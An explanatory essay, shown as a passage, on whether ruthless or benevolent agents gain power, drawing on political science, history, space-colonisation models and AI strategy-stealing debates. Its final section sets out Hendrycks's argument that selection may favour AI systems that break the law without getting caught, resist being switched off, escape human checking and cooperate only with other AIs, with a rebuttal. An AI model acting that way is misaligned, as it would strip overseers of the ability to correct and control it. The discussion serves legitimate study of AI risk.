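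Dominance and prestige were both associated with influence. When students rated each other, perceived influence had a correlation of 0.68 with dominance and 0.57 with prestige. Dominance and prestige each had a much weaker correlation, 0.17, with influence on the group's actual decision, so each accounted for only about 3 per cent of the differences in that influence. Students liked the people they respected. They neither liked nor disliked the dominant students much, but outside observers found the dominant students slightly less likeable.

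The students didn't have much to fear in a 20-minute exercise about moon supplies. Their average dominance score was only 2.3 out of 7, so most of the "dominant" students were probably just pushy.

In *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, Redhead, Cheng and colleagues followed 263 students who spent a 16-week semester working in 66 groups on a project worth 30 per cent of each student's grade. Near the start, both dominance and prestige were associated with higher rank. After that, only prestige clearly raised a student's rank. Its estimated effect was 0.33 (plausible range 0.05 to 0.66), compared with 0.12 for dominance (−0.09 to 0.38).

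Those ranges overlap, so the study doesn't prove that fear stopped working. But the pattern makes sense if bullies do best among strangers, as cheats do in short matches of the prisoner's dilemma. Once the others know what a bully contributes, they can ignore him. Redhead and colleagues expect dominance to last longer where violence is normal or where an official position lets someone punish others. Rulers have that power, which the students lacked.

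### Why small ruling circles reward ruthlessness

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow explain rulers' behaviour by how many people they need to please. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a democracy it may include millions of voters, while a military dictator may need only a few dozen officers.

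Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on keeping his supporters. If he needs 100 of them, he can give each one $1 million. If he needs 10 million supporters, he can give each one only $10, so he would do better to spend the money on roads or schools that all of them can use. A democratic leader may therefore build more schools than a dictator even if she cares no more about children.

A small coalition also makes supporters more loyal, as long as there are plenty of people who could replace them. Imagine a supporter who gets 1 unit a year from the ruler and expects this to continue for 20 years. A challenger offers him 10 units to switch sides. After the first year, the challenger will choose a permanent coalition of the same size at random from a selectorate of 10,000:

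| Size of the winning coalition | Chance of being kept | Value of staying loyal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 20 | 10 + 0.01 × 19 = 10.2 |
| 6,000 | 60% | 20 | 10 + 0.60 × 19 = 21.4 |

With a coalition of 100, the supporter stays loyal because he would probably lose his place under the challenger. The ruler can then keep most of the revenue or spend it on police. He has to pay his supporters reliably, but under the theory he has no reason to be kind to anyone else.

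Leopold II of Belgium is the best-known illustration because he ruled two very different countries at once. In Belgium he had to work with an elected parliament, and during his reign the country restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote. In the Congo, which was his personal property from 1885 to 1908, he needed only the men who collected rubber and ivory for him. They took hostages and mutilated people to enforce quotas, and millions of Congolese died. Leopold's character can't explain the difference, since the same man ruled both countries, but racism and distance might explain some of it, along with the number of people whose support he needed.

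Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tested the theory on records of rulers and governments over nearly two centuries. They reported that rulers with small coalitions tended to last longer if they survived their early period in office, and spent less on things that benefited the whole population. The main difficulty is measuring a coalition's size, which nobody can observe directly. They estimated it from how a country selected its leaders, and this estimate overlaps heavily with ordinary measures of democracy. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that most of the results disappeared after a proper adjustment for democracy. The theory's defenders answered with new tests, and in 2022 Bueno de Mesquita and Smith published a new measure of coalition size.

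Dictators also have good reason to fear their own supporters. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32. A dictator may therefore kill a powerful general before the general can act. But if he kills too many generals, the others may decide that a coup is safer than waiting. Being ruthless towards people he doesn't need carries much less risk.

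### Cruel rulers and survivorship bias

A system that rewards ruthlessness may also attract cruel people. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent people often rise to power. They define malevolent people as those with very high levels of at least some of four traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin repeatedly turned against former friends, gave detailed instructions for torture and ordered that victims' loved ones watch.

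Such people may rise partly because they want power more than others do. Althaus and Baumann also think the most dangerous people have enough self-control to hide what they are like. Psychologists mostly study psychopaths in prison, and those who never get caught may be quite different. If so, surveys and prison studies could both underestimate how well ruthlessness works for capable people.

Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who caused disasters and overlook it in those who did good. They also list autocrats who seemed more benevolent, including Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Gorbachev. But Atatürk's courts hanged political opponents, and Lee's government imprisoned some of its opponents without trial. Gorbachev let eastern Europe leave the Soviet bloc with little use of force, and two years later the Soviet Union dissolved and he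 lost office.

Of the ten dictators Althaus and Baumann name as clearly malevolent, five held power until they died of natural causes, including Mao and François Duvalier of Haiti. The other five, including Mussolini and Ceaușescu, lost power through war or revolt. More importantly, the list leaves out all the cruel people who never became dictators, so conclusions drawn from it are subject to survivorship bias.

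Suppose 1,000 ruthless officers try to seize power and 50 succeed, while 100 officers who avoid unprovoked violence try and 10 succeed. The ruthless officers had a 5 per cent chance of success and the others had 10 per cent. But a history of the period would describe 50 ruthless rulers and 10 nicer ones, so its readers could easily conclude that ruthlessness works.

Examples of famous conquerors can mislead in the same way. Suppose 1,000 kings each fight up to ten wars, with a 70 per cent chance of winning each, and stop after their first defeat. About 28 will win all ten. They may become famous for their boldness, though they were no better than the 972 who lost. Francisco Solano López of Paraguay was as aggressive as many famous conquerors, but few people outside South America remember him. In the 1860s he fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay at the same time, lost a large part of his country's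 population and died in battle.

Gentle losers can also go unrecorded. In 1835 about 900 Māori landed on the Chatham Islands, where the Moriori had a long-standing law against killing. The Moriori held a council and decided not to fight. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the survivors. Other peoples who refused to fight may have vanished without leaving a record, which would make niceness look safer than it was. The bias can therefore run in either direction, and historical anecdotes can't show which direction matters more. Finding out requires counting failures as well as successes.

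### Revolts with and without violence

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or free a territory, according to the Weatherhead Center's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they reported that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

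Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* attributes the difference mostly to the size of the movements. Larger movements do better, and more people will join a movement if they don't expect to kill or be killed. Soldiers are also less willing to fire on an unarmed crowd, which may include their relatives. A dictator who needs the army can lose power quickly if its officers refuse to shoot.

Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful since then. Wilmot (2021), who trains and organises grassroots activists, reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 52 to 34 per cent in Chenoweth's later data. The rate for violent campaigns fell to 8 per cent, the lowest in a century. Both kinds of campaign now usually fail, but nonviolent ones succeed about four times as often as violent ones, up from about twice as often.

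Chenoweth's essay *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline partly to governments getting better at responding and partly to changes in the movements themselves. The average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of a country's population at its peak in the 1990s, but only 1.3 per cent since 2010. Organisers can use social media to fill a square quickly, but a crowd that meets online may find it harder to organise a long strike.

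The comparison has a serious weakness, because rebels don't choose their methods at random. People may march when they think soldiers won't shoot, and take up arms when marching has already failed. Violent campaigns would then fail more often even if violence itself didn't reduce their chances of success. The political scientist Alexei Anisin also argued in 2020 that the data omitted some failed nonviolent campaigns, and that many campaigns classed as nonviolent included riots or other unarmed violence.

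Nonviolence is also a much stricter standard than nice conduct, which allows people to fight back, as an armed rebel may be doing after years of government attacks. An unarmed campaigner may want to seize power as much as any general does. Protesters can also remove a ruler without replacing him. Egyptian protesters forced out Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but the army took power again two years later.

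### When repression works

Repression can provoke revolt instead of obedience. In Bangladesh in 2024, security forces fired on students protesting about government jobs, and the protests turned into a revolt against the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, who fled the country in August. The United Nations human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died.

Yuri Zhukov argues in *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)* (2023) that low and moderate repression typically provoke such a backlash, but extreme repression typically does not. Killing a few people gives their relatives and friends a reason to join the opposition. But if the government kills enough people, the opposition can no longer replace its losses, and the revolt collapses even if most of the victims were innocent. Zhukov found this pattern in detailed data from Chechnya and in a comparison of conflicts in 71 countries.

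A government that doubles a small amount of repression may therefore make its position worse, while one that is already very brutal may gain by becoming more so. Zhukov found that the level at which repression begins to work varies from place to place, so a ruler can't know in advance how many people he would have to kill. Many governments can't reach that level or don't want to.

Governments usually repress more where they face more resistance, which makes it hard to separate the effect of repression from its causes. Jason Lyall addressed this problem in a 2009 study of Chechnya, where Russian artillery often shelled villages almost at random. He compared shelled villages with similar ones that were not shelled, and found that insurgent attacks fell by 24 per cent more in the shelled villages. This is good evidence that indiscriminate violence can reduce attacks where it happens, but it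 doesn't show that such violence wins wars, since fighters may move elsewhere.

The longer-term effects are harder to measure. In 1982 the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, crushed a revolt in the city of Hama by shelling it and killing thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands. He faced no comparable revolt for the rest of his life. His son Bashar used similar methods against an uprising that began in 2011, and rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The family kept power for 42 years after Hama, so the massacre may well have served its purpose. But Bashar might have found it easier to make peace in 2011 if his opponents had not remembered the massacre.

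### Democracies at war

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam examined wars between states since 1816 in *Democracies at War* (2002). They found that democracies won more often than other states, whether they started the war or not. These are the percentages of wars that each kind of state won, leaving out draws:

| | Started the war | Came under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracies** | 93% | 63% |
| **Mixed regimes** | 58% | 40% |
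| **Dictatorships** | 60% | 34% |

Reiter and Stam gave two main explanations. Elected leaders expect voters to punish them for losing, so they start wars only when they are very likely to win. Soldiers from democracies also fight with more initiative. A dictator who fears a coup may prefer obedient officers to capable ones, while an elected leader can let good officers make decisions.

Decent treatment of prisoners may help as well. Reiter and Stam argued that soldiers surrender more readily to an enemy they expect to treat them well. In 1945 many German soldiers fled west to surrender to the British or Americans instead of the Soviets. By contrast, more than 3 million captured Soviet soldiers died in German hands, which gave others who heard about it a strong reason to fight on.

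However, the table compares states by their type of government, not by how nicely they behaved. Its most impressive figure covers only about 15 wars, all started by democracies, which often means that they attacked first. All three kinds of state won more often when they started the war, but this doesn't show that attacking first helps, because states tend to attack when they expect to win. The column for states that came under attack is the closest to a test of nice conduct. Democracies did better there too, but many of them were also richer or had stronger allies.

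Michael Desch makes this objection in *Democracy and Victory* (2002), arguing that many of the wars were not fair tests. In some, the democracy was far stronger than its opponent, and in others it fought beside powerful dictatorships. The Soviet Union, for example, did most of the fighting against the German army in the Second World War, so Britain's victory is weak evidence that democracy helps win wars. Desch concludes that the type of government hardly matters once wealth, population and other sources of strength are taken into account.

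In 2009, Alexander Downes pointed out that Reiter and Stam had left out draws and had counted some states that joined a war later as if they had started it. When he included draws and treated the late joiners separately, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. In earlier work, he had found that democracies in long wars of attrition were, if anything, more likely than other states to attack civilians. Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which continued for months after the armistice, contributed to the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people.

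The safest conclusion is that treating their own citizens better doesn't put states at a large military disadvantage. Dictatorships can ignore public opinion, force people to fight and shoot deserters, yet none of the three analyses found that this made them more likely to win. There is much less evidence about whether being nice to foreigners is a disadvantage, because so few powerful states have tried it consistently.

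### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

One state, Britain, did make large sacrifices for foreigners. It banned its own slave trade in 1807 and spent the next sixty years trying to stop everyone else's. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain an average of 1.8 per cent of its national income every year and that about 5,000 people died, many of them from disease on naval patrols. Most of the cost came from the sugar trade rather than naval spending. British sugar planters could no longer buy new slaves, while their competitors in Cuba and Brazil could, and British consumers paid more for sugar as a result.

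How much the disadvantage from a cost of 1.8 per cent a year compounds depends on what Britain would otherwise have done with the money. If it had invested all of it at a return of 10 per cent a year, its economy would have grown about 0.18 percentage points faster and been about 11 per cent larger after 60 years. If it had invested only a tenth and consumed the rest, its economy would have been about 1 per cent larger.

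Britain was still the leading naval and industrial power when the Atlantic slave trade ended in the 1860s, which shows that a state can make a large and lasting sacrifice without losing its position. Britain might still have been stronger without its campaign against the trade. It also had a long lead and was protected by the sea. A weaker state with hostile neighbours might not have survived the loss of 11 per cent of its economy, or dared to risk it.

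Kaufmann and Pape explain the campaign mainly by British politics. The abolitionists were a minority, but the main parliamentary groups were often so evenly balanced that governments needed their votes. Politicians often gave them what they wanted just to get their support. Yeroen had the same kind of leverage at Arnhem, where two rivals both needed his help. The abolitionists' own motives were only partly benevolent, since many were less concerned with Africans than with cleansing Britain of a sin.

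The campaign also used considerable force. British ships stopped and seized vessels from countries at peace with Britain. In 1850 the navy entered Brazilian ports to capture and burn slave ships, and Brazil soon passed an effective ban on the trade. In 1851 the navy bombarded Lagos and replaced the king with a rival who promised to end the trade there. Gentler methods had been failing for decades. Several governments had signed treaties against the trade and taken British money, but had done little to enforce the treaties.

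## Whether good agents can copy ruthless strategies

Britain used a conqueror's methods to fight the slave trade. Perhaps benevolent agents can likewise always copy whatever brings power, then use the power for their own ends. Theorists call this strategy stealing. If it always works, benevolent motives are not a handicap, although nice conduct may still be one.

Rivals have long copied each other. According to the Greek historian Polybius, the Romans had no experience building large warships when they first went to war with Carthage, so they copied a Carthaginian ship that had run aground. The design worked equally well no matter what its crew was fighting for.

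Much of the debate about strategy stealing concerns the settlement of space. Nobody owns the distant stars, and a race for them could last billions of years, so even a tiny handicap might be decisive.

### A race between the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who spread from star to star. Each colony uses the resources around its star to build and launch probes, and the probes that survive the journey found new colonies. Nobody can enforce property rights in an unclaimed star, so whoever arrives first gets it. Colonists differ in what they want, and their descendants resemble them. After enough generations, the only colonists left at the front are those who do whatever keeps them moving fastest.

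Colonists who travel safely get overtaken. However many probes a colony at the front launches, on average only one survives to found another colony. If two survived on average, the colony could have travelled faster at greater risk without dying out, and colonists who did so would have pulled ahead. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of settling down. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and moves on, leaving the slow-burning trunks.

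As in Bostrom's two futures, colonists can lose this race without anyone attacking them, but only over many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection can act many times. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation could instead send probes directly to other galaxies, using few resources by astronomical standards. A journey of 5 billion light years takes 500 million generations if each hop covers 10 light years, but only five if each covers a billion. An advantage of 1 per cent per generation would add up to only about 5 per cent after five generations.

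### Expanding first and living well later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people leading happy, interesting lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed and wait to create happy lives until there was little left to claim.

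The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions to do this. But any such probe already has to store an enormous amount of information to navigate, build factories and copy itself. Shulman estimated that the extra instructions might take up a billionth of that storage. Since storage is only a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by about one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind by the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years. Collisions with meteorites and uneven gaps between stars would matter far more.

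In an endless universe, even this handicap would eventually be decisive. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light years apart, and the faster one's probes can fly straight past stars that the slower one has settled. The faster civilisation will eventually surround the slower one:

| How much slower | Farthest the slower civilisation can spread |
|---|---|
| 1 part in 100 | about 1,000 light years |
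| 1 part in a million | about 10 million light years |
| 1 part in a trillion | about 10 trillion light years |

But because the universe is expanding, Shulman notes, only galaxies within a few billion light years are within reach. A handicap of one part in a trillion would not have time to matter, but one of 1 per cent would confine the slower civilisation to a small part of its own galaxy.

Hanson agreed in a comment that patient colonists could compete as aggressively as the rest and use a star only after the front had moved on. But he said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

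Hanson's own later paper, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), supports part of Shulman's argument. Hanson says that colonists could stay competitive for a long time even if they occasionally left a tiny fraction of their resources far behind the front. The few who stayed could then resettle the region and make it "lively and full". Selection at the front would only weakly disfavour leaving anyone behind. Hanson claimed only that the whole model had at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants.

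To match the Locusts' speed, the Eudaimonians would have to waste some energy too. A probe travelling at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light needs about 3.5 times as much energy as one travelling at 99 per cent, although it is less than 1 per cent faster. The Locusts would gladly burn the extra fuel, and the Eudaimonians would have to do the same whenever the territory they would otherwise lose was worth more than the fuel. Shulman expects them to stop well before the end of the race, when few unclaimed stars remain. But even if nobody wasted anything, an equal split might leave the Eudaimonians with only half of what they could have achieved alone.

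### Christiano's assumption

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea its best-known form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). His assumption is that if an AI system that doesn't share human goals can use a strategy to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources can use a similar one to gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

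Suppose a ruthless AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each could copy the AI's strategy. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep 99 per cent of all influence.

The name comes from the mathematics of games. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, pretend to be the second player and use the same strategy. Since an extra mark never hurts the player who made it, both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. So no such strategy exists. Real struggles are rarely this symmetrical, and Christiano says there is no clean argument for his assumption. He treats it as a reasonable default and lists eleven ways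 it could fail.

Some of the failures have little to do with niceness, such as the difficulty of building AI systems that do what people want. Christiano also notes that a parliament might have obscure rules that help one set of values in a way its opponents can't copy. Other failures particularly affect benevolent or scrupulous agents.

### What a kind agent can't copy

An agent that cares about people has to keep them alive. A machine that needs no food or air could release a plague or poison the atmosphere, and humans would gain nothing by doing the same to it. Protecting people also uses resources that an uncaring agent could use for something else. In the first days of September 1939, for example, Britain used trains to evacuate about 1.5 million people, most of them children, from its cities.

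People with more to lose are also easier to threaten. Suppose a government controls 99 units of resources, and its enemy controls 1 unit and a weapon that would destroy everything. If the government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he will use the weapon, it would do better to give him up to 4.95 units than to take the risk, as long as he then gives up the weapon. He would lose only 1 unit by using it. The government can't easily copy his threat, because he knows how much it values its 99 units. It might deter him by binding itself never to pay, but if he carried out the threat anyway, everything would be destroyed.

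Reckless agents can end up with more resources in total than cautious ones, even if most of the reckless agents would have been better off being cautious. Suppose a dangerous technology has an even chance of tripling its user's resources or destroying the user. Two hundred groups start with 1 unit each, and the hundred reckless ones use the technology while the hundred cautious ones don't. Afterwards the 50 surviving reckless groups have a total of 150 units and the cautious groups have 100. The cautious groups could copy them, but only by accepting that about half of their people would die. If an accident could destroy everyone, the cautious groups would share the danger without gaining anything from the technology.

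Thinking before acting also takes time. In his July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith suggests that less reflective agents may have an advantage even when they make mistakes by their own standards. If a civilisation spends a thousand years deciding whether it should settle other galaxies, a less thoughtful one may take them first.

The most obvious obstacle to copying a ruthless strategy is having scruples about means. Carlsmith's example is a competitor that wants only to make as many paper clips as possible and will lie, cheat and steal to do it. Someone who refuses on principle to do these things can't copy that strategy. Someone willing to break rules for a good cause may still object to the harm that copying would do. If forced labour made an economy grow 1 per cent faster, a ruler who cared about nobody would adopt it, but a benevolent ruler would have to weigh the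 workers' misery against whatever good she hoped to do with the proceeds.

Carlsmith doesn't think the recent success of liberal states rules this out. Such states have done well against dictatorships for about a century, but he considers that a small sample of possible political systems. A much crueller system that hasn't been tried could be more competitive.

Benevolent people also spend money on the present. Suppose the AI in Christiano's example invests its whole 1 per cent in future influence, while humans invest only a tenth of their 99 per cent and spend the rest on themselves and each other. The AI then makes about 9 per cent of the total investment (1 part in 10.9). Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage, because the resources that humans do set aside for the future can grow as fast as the AI's. But if humans withdraw an extra 1 per cent of those resources every year to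 help someone, they fall further behind every year.

### Waste and locust values

Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks Alexander treats as one in "Meditations on Moloch". In the first, competition makes everyone worse off by their own standards. In the second, competition favours one side's values over another's, even if nothing is wasted. Agreements can solve the first problem but often not the second.

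Suppose two civilisations are racing for 200 galaxies, and each can travel faster by burning 40 per cent of the galaxies it takes. If neither burns any, each gets 100. If both do, each still takes 100 but has only 60 left. If only one does, it takes 180 and has 108 left, while the other gets 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer 100 galaxies to 60, even if one of them wants galaxies only to make paper clips, so both have a reason to sign a treaty that they can enforce.

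A locust has no reason to sign a treaty that slows both sides down, because it cares about how fast it takes galaxies, not about what is left of them. Two ordinary rivals would rather spend less on weapons, but a locust that enjoys building them doesn't regret an arms race. Locusts might still accept a border if a war would slow their growth, but they wouldn't agree to stop wasting what was on their own side.

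Carlsmith concedes that he is choosing the most awkward competitor he can think of. He agreed, when asked, that this is "a little cheat-sy", since many ruthless agents would have scruples, dependants or expensive tastes of their own. He also thinks competitiveness depends on the environment, as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. But he expects some pressure towards locust values, because an agent that comes to want power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that wants it for something else.

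A world of locusts might not be completely worthless. The locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and defeat intelligent rivals, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether such minds would be conscious. Competition might also produce great variety instead of endless copies of one creature. He is less hopeful about love and friendship. Locusts might cooperate with useful allies, but he sees little reason for them to be kind to the weak. A commenter on Millidge's talk *When does competition lead to recognisable values* similarly doubts that competition among advanced AI systems would maximise friendship, play or democracy, since the systems could merge or copy themselves instead.

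### Whether defence is easier in space

A benevolent civilisation doesn't have to match every locust weapon if it can defend its territory cheaply. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself for much less than it would cost to invade. Millidge reaches a similar conclusion about wars between galaxies by considering three kinds of weapon:

- Lasers arrive without warning, but they can't change direction. Someone in the Andromeda galaxy would see a target here as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Anything that moved unpredictably in those 5 million years would be safe.
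- Fast projectiles can steer towards a target. But if one crossed the same distance at 90 per cent of the speed of light, defenders who saw the launch would have about 280,000 years to prepare. They wouldn't have to destroy it, only push it slightly off course.
- Invasion ships have to slow down. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's explanation that they must carry their own braking fuel, which the attackers must also accelerate. If stopping took 19 tonnes of fuel for each tonne of ship, the attackers would have to launch 20 tonnes for every tonne that arrived.

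The argument depends on defenders being spread out and mobile. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk, who thinks defence is about 80 per cent likely to have the advantage, points out that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge attacks. Defenders would then have to choose between safety and efficiency. Some weapons might also destroy everything without winning territory for anyone.

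Shorter distances could favour the attacker. *Colder War*, an essay by Gwern, argues that deterrence would fail in space and that somebody would almost certainly strike first. It contrasts nuclear weapons with conventional armies, which take weeks or months to mobilise and can be held off by fortifications. Gwern's argument is compatible with Millidge's, because two colonies in one solar system would have much less warning of an attack than two galaxies. Humanity today lives on a single planet whose position an attacker could predict far in advance.

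Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defence would win. Even if they are right, easy defence would help a slow civilisation keep what it had, but not claim anything new. It would also make arriving first more valuable, because nobody could take the territory away later, and this would increase the advantage of agents who launched their probes without stopping to think.

### Whether the copier is still nice

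Shulman's Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts without harming anyone, as long as the stars they settle are uninhabited. They have to be fast and patient, but they don't have to lie, steal or attack, and their motives remain benevolent.

Surprise attacks are different, because a nice agent can copy one only after a rival has used it. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine gas at Ypres, in Belgium. Britain condemned the attack and used gas itself at Loos five months later. The head start let Germany kill many soldiers but didn't win it the war. But an agent eliminated by the first attack has no chance to copy it.

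An agent that copies every ruthless strategy, including striking first, may still care about others. But until it has won, nobody can easily tell it from a ruthless agent, so it loses the trust that, according to Robert Frank, makes visible kindness useful. People who might have joined a kind ruler have little reason to join one who lies and kills as her rivals do but says she will stop later.

She may not stop, either. In December 1917 the Bolsheviks set up a secret police force to defend their revolution and called it an Extraordinary Commission. Under a series of other names, it lasted almost as long as the Soviet state. Rulers get used to ruthless methods, promote people who are good at them, and may never feel secure enough to give them up. Shulman's probes could avoid some of these problems by checking their instructions against stored copies, which human governments can't do.

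### The price of policing competitors

A majority can also stop a ruthless minority instead of copying it. *The strategy-stealing assumption* notes that a majority can steal a minority's strategies but not the other way around. A group with 99 per cent of the world's resources can outvote, tax or imprison the remaining 1 per cent, which can't do the same in return. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge similarly points out that being more powerful than any other person is far from being more powerful than everyone else combined.

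A small tax can be enough to contain ruthless agents if the majority acts early. If ruthless agents start with 1 per cent of all wealth and their wealth grows 1 per cent faster per generation than everyone else's, they need about 460 generations to reach half. A tax of slightly less than 1 per cent of their wealth in each generation would cancel their advantage. Either Bostrom's singleton or a lasting alliance could collect it. However, the majority would have to recognise the ruthless agents and keep collecting the tax for as long as those agents existed.

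Waiting can make enforcement impossible. According to Hanson, the crucial period begins when people can first send competing colonists to the stars. While the centre is growing quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped expeditions after anyone who breaks the rules. Once its growth and innovation slow, it can no longer control colonists who are far enough ahead.

In a 1998 email, Hanson called such colonists "sooners", the name for settlers who slipped into Oklahoma before the official start of the 1889 land rush. The government could take a sooner's land back later because the land, the settler and the courts were all in one country. In space, Hanson wrote, the resources needed to catch sooners would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. For example, if catching someone with a lead of one light year took ten times the resources he had used, a lead of three light years might take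 a thousand times as much. Wei Dai replied that the police would have to be other colonists in the same area. Enough of the colonists at the front would then have to be willing to slow down and enforce the rules.

Prevention also raises a moral problem. A locust that has taken only empty stars hasn't harmed anyone, so attacking it would be a first strike. A community could try to avoid this by agreeing on limits before anyone left, with penalties that everyone knew about. But a locust that never accepted the agreement might reasonably say that the police attacked first.

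Carlsmith discusses bans on creating agents with locust values, along with limits on reproduction, space settlement, weapons and new technology. He finds such measures frightening and compares them to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. A government strong enough to stop every dangerous competitor could also become a tyranny, protect incompetent monopolies or prevent people from learning anything new. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would probably require considerable restraint on competition, at least from locusts.

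The philosopher Will MacAskill gave another reason for caution in a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin. He argued that people don't know enough about the best possible future to aim directly for it, and that locking in today's best guesses could make their mistakes permanent. He thinks it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligent AI than for any single actor to.

Restraint within a community also does not bind outsiders. In the 1630s the Tokugawa shoguns of Japan banned their subjects from travelling abroad and restricted foreign trade to a few places. They made regional lords leave their families in the capital as hostages. Japan then had more than two centuries of almost unbroken peace. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogun's government had no navy that could stop them and signed a treaty the following year.

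## Whether selection will make AI systems ruthless

Good agents can copy ruthless strategies only if there are good agents to begin with. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition may leave few of them among AI systems, even if some developers try hard to build kind ones. His argument has three steps:

1. AI systems vary, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for selection.
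2. Selection tends to favour selfish traits.
3. The most influential AI systems will therefore be those that promote their own spread, at people's expense if necessary.

The first step is the easiest to defend. Companies and armies want different systems for different jobs, and developers reuse the data, designs and training methods that worked before. They also imitate competitors. In Hendrycks's example, Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft built Internet Explorer's replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

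For the second step, Hendrycks points to animals such as lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would soon be outcompeted. But he calls any behaviour selfish if it helps the thing doing it to spread at others' expense, whatever its intentions. An AI system that takes over someone's job can be selfish in this sense, as can a power loom. Selfishness so defined is much broader than ruthlessness, so an argument that AI systems will be selfish doesn't by itself show that they will lie or kill.

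Hendrycks's more specific examples do involve ruthlessness. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and another tells its system never to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options, so it should earn its company more. A system that is hard to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks expects companies to check their systems' work carefully at first, stop checking after months without a mistake, and eventually let the systems control bank accounts and hire and fire people. He expects companies that refuse to do this to fall behind.

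Selection could act quickly. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At 100 generations an hour, even a 1 per cent advantage would become overwhelming within five hours.

### Why cooperation might leave people out

AI systems that deal with each other repeatedly may well learn to cooperate. Hendrycks accepts this, but doubts that they would extend the cooperation to people much less capable than themselves. If a system loses 1 unit each time it helps people and gains only half a unit from their help in return, it ends every round half a unit worse off, however many rounds there are. For the same reason, people rarely cooperate with ravens. A good reputation among humans would also matter little to a system that no longer needed them.

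Kinship and group competition could make matters worse. AI systems have more in common with each other than with people, so selection for helping relatives would favour helping other AI systems. A team that included both AI systems and people, which Hendrycks compares to a jury of adults and toddlers, might also lose to one made up only of AI systems.

He is more hopeful about incentives, artificial consciences and coalitions like the ones Boehm's foragers formed against bullies. Such a coalition would probably need AI members, since people alone might be too slow to restrain a system that thought a million times faster than they did. That system would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a conversation.

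### Dogs and wolves

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because owners kill dogs that attack people or stop them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses a definition of selection that includes breeding but draws conclusions that follow only for wild animals.

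In their view, the effect of selection depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard, and most of them want obedient systems. AI development also differs from wild evolution in that engineers make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for random mutations, and borrow improvements from unrelated systems.

Competition between companies needn't change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments regulate the industry. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, though critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety.

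Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has far more uses and its designers don't fully understand how it works. They point out that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although their crops sometimes turned out poisonous.

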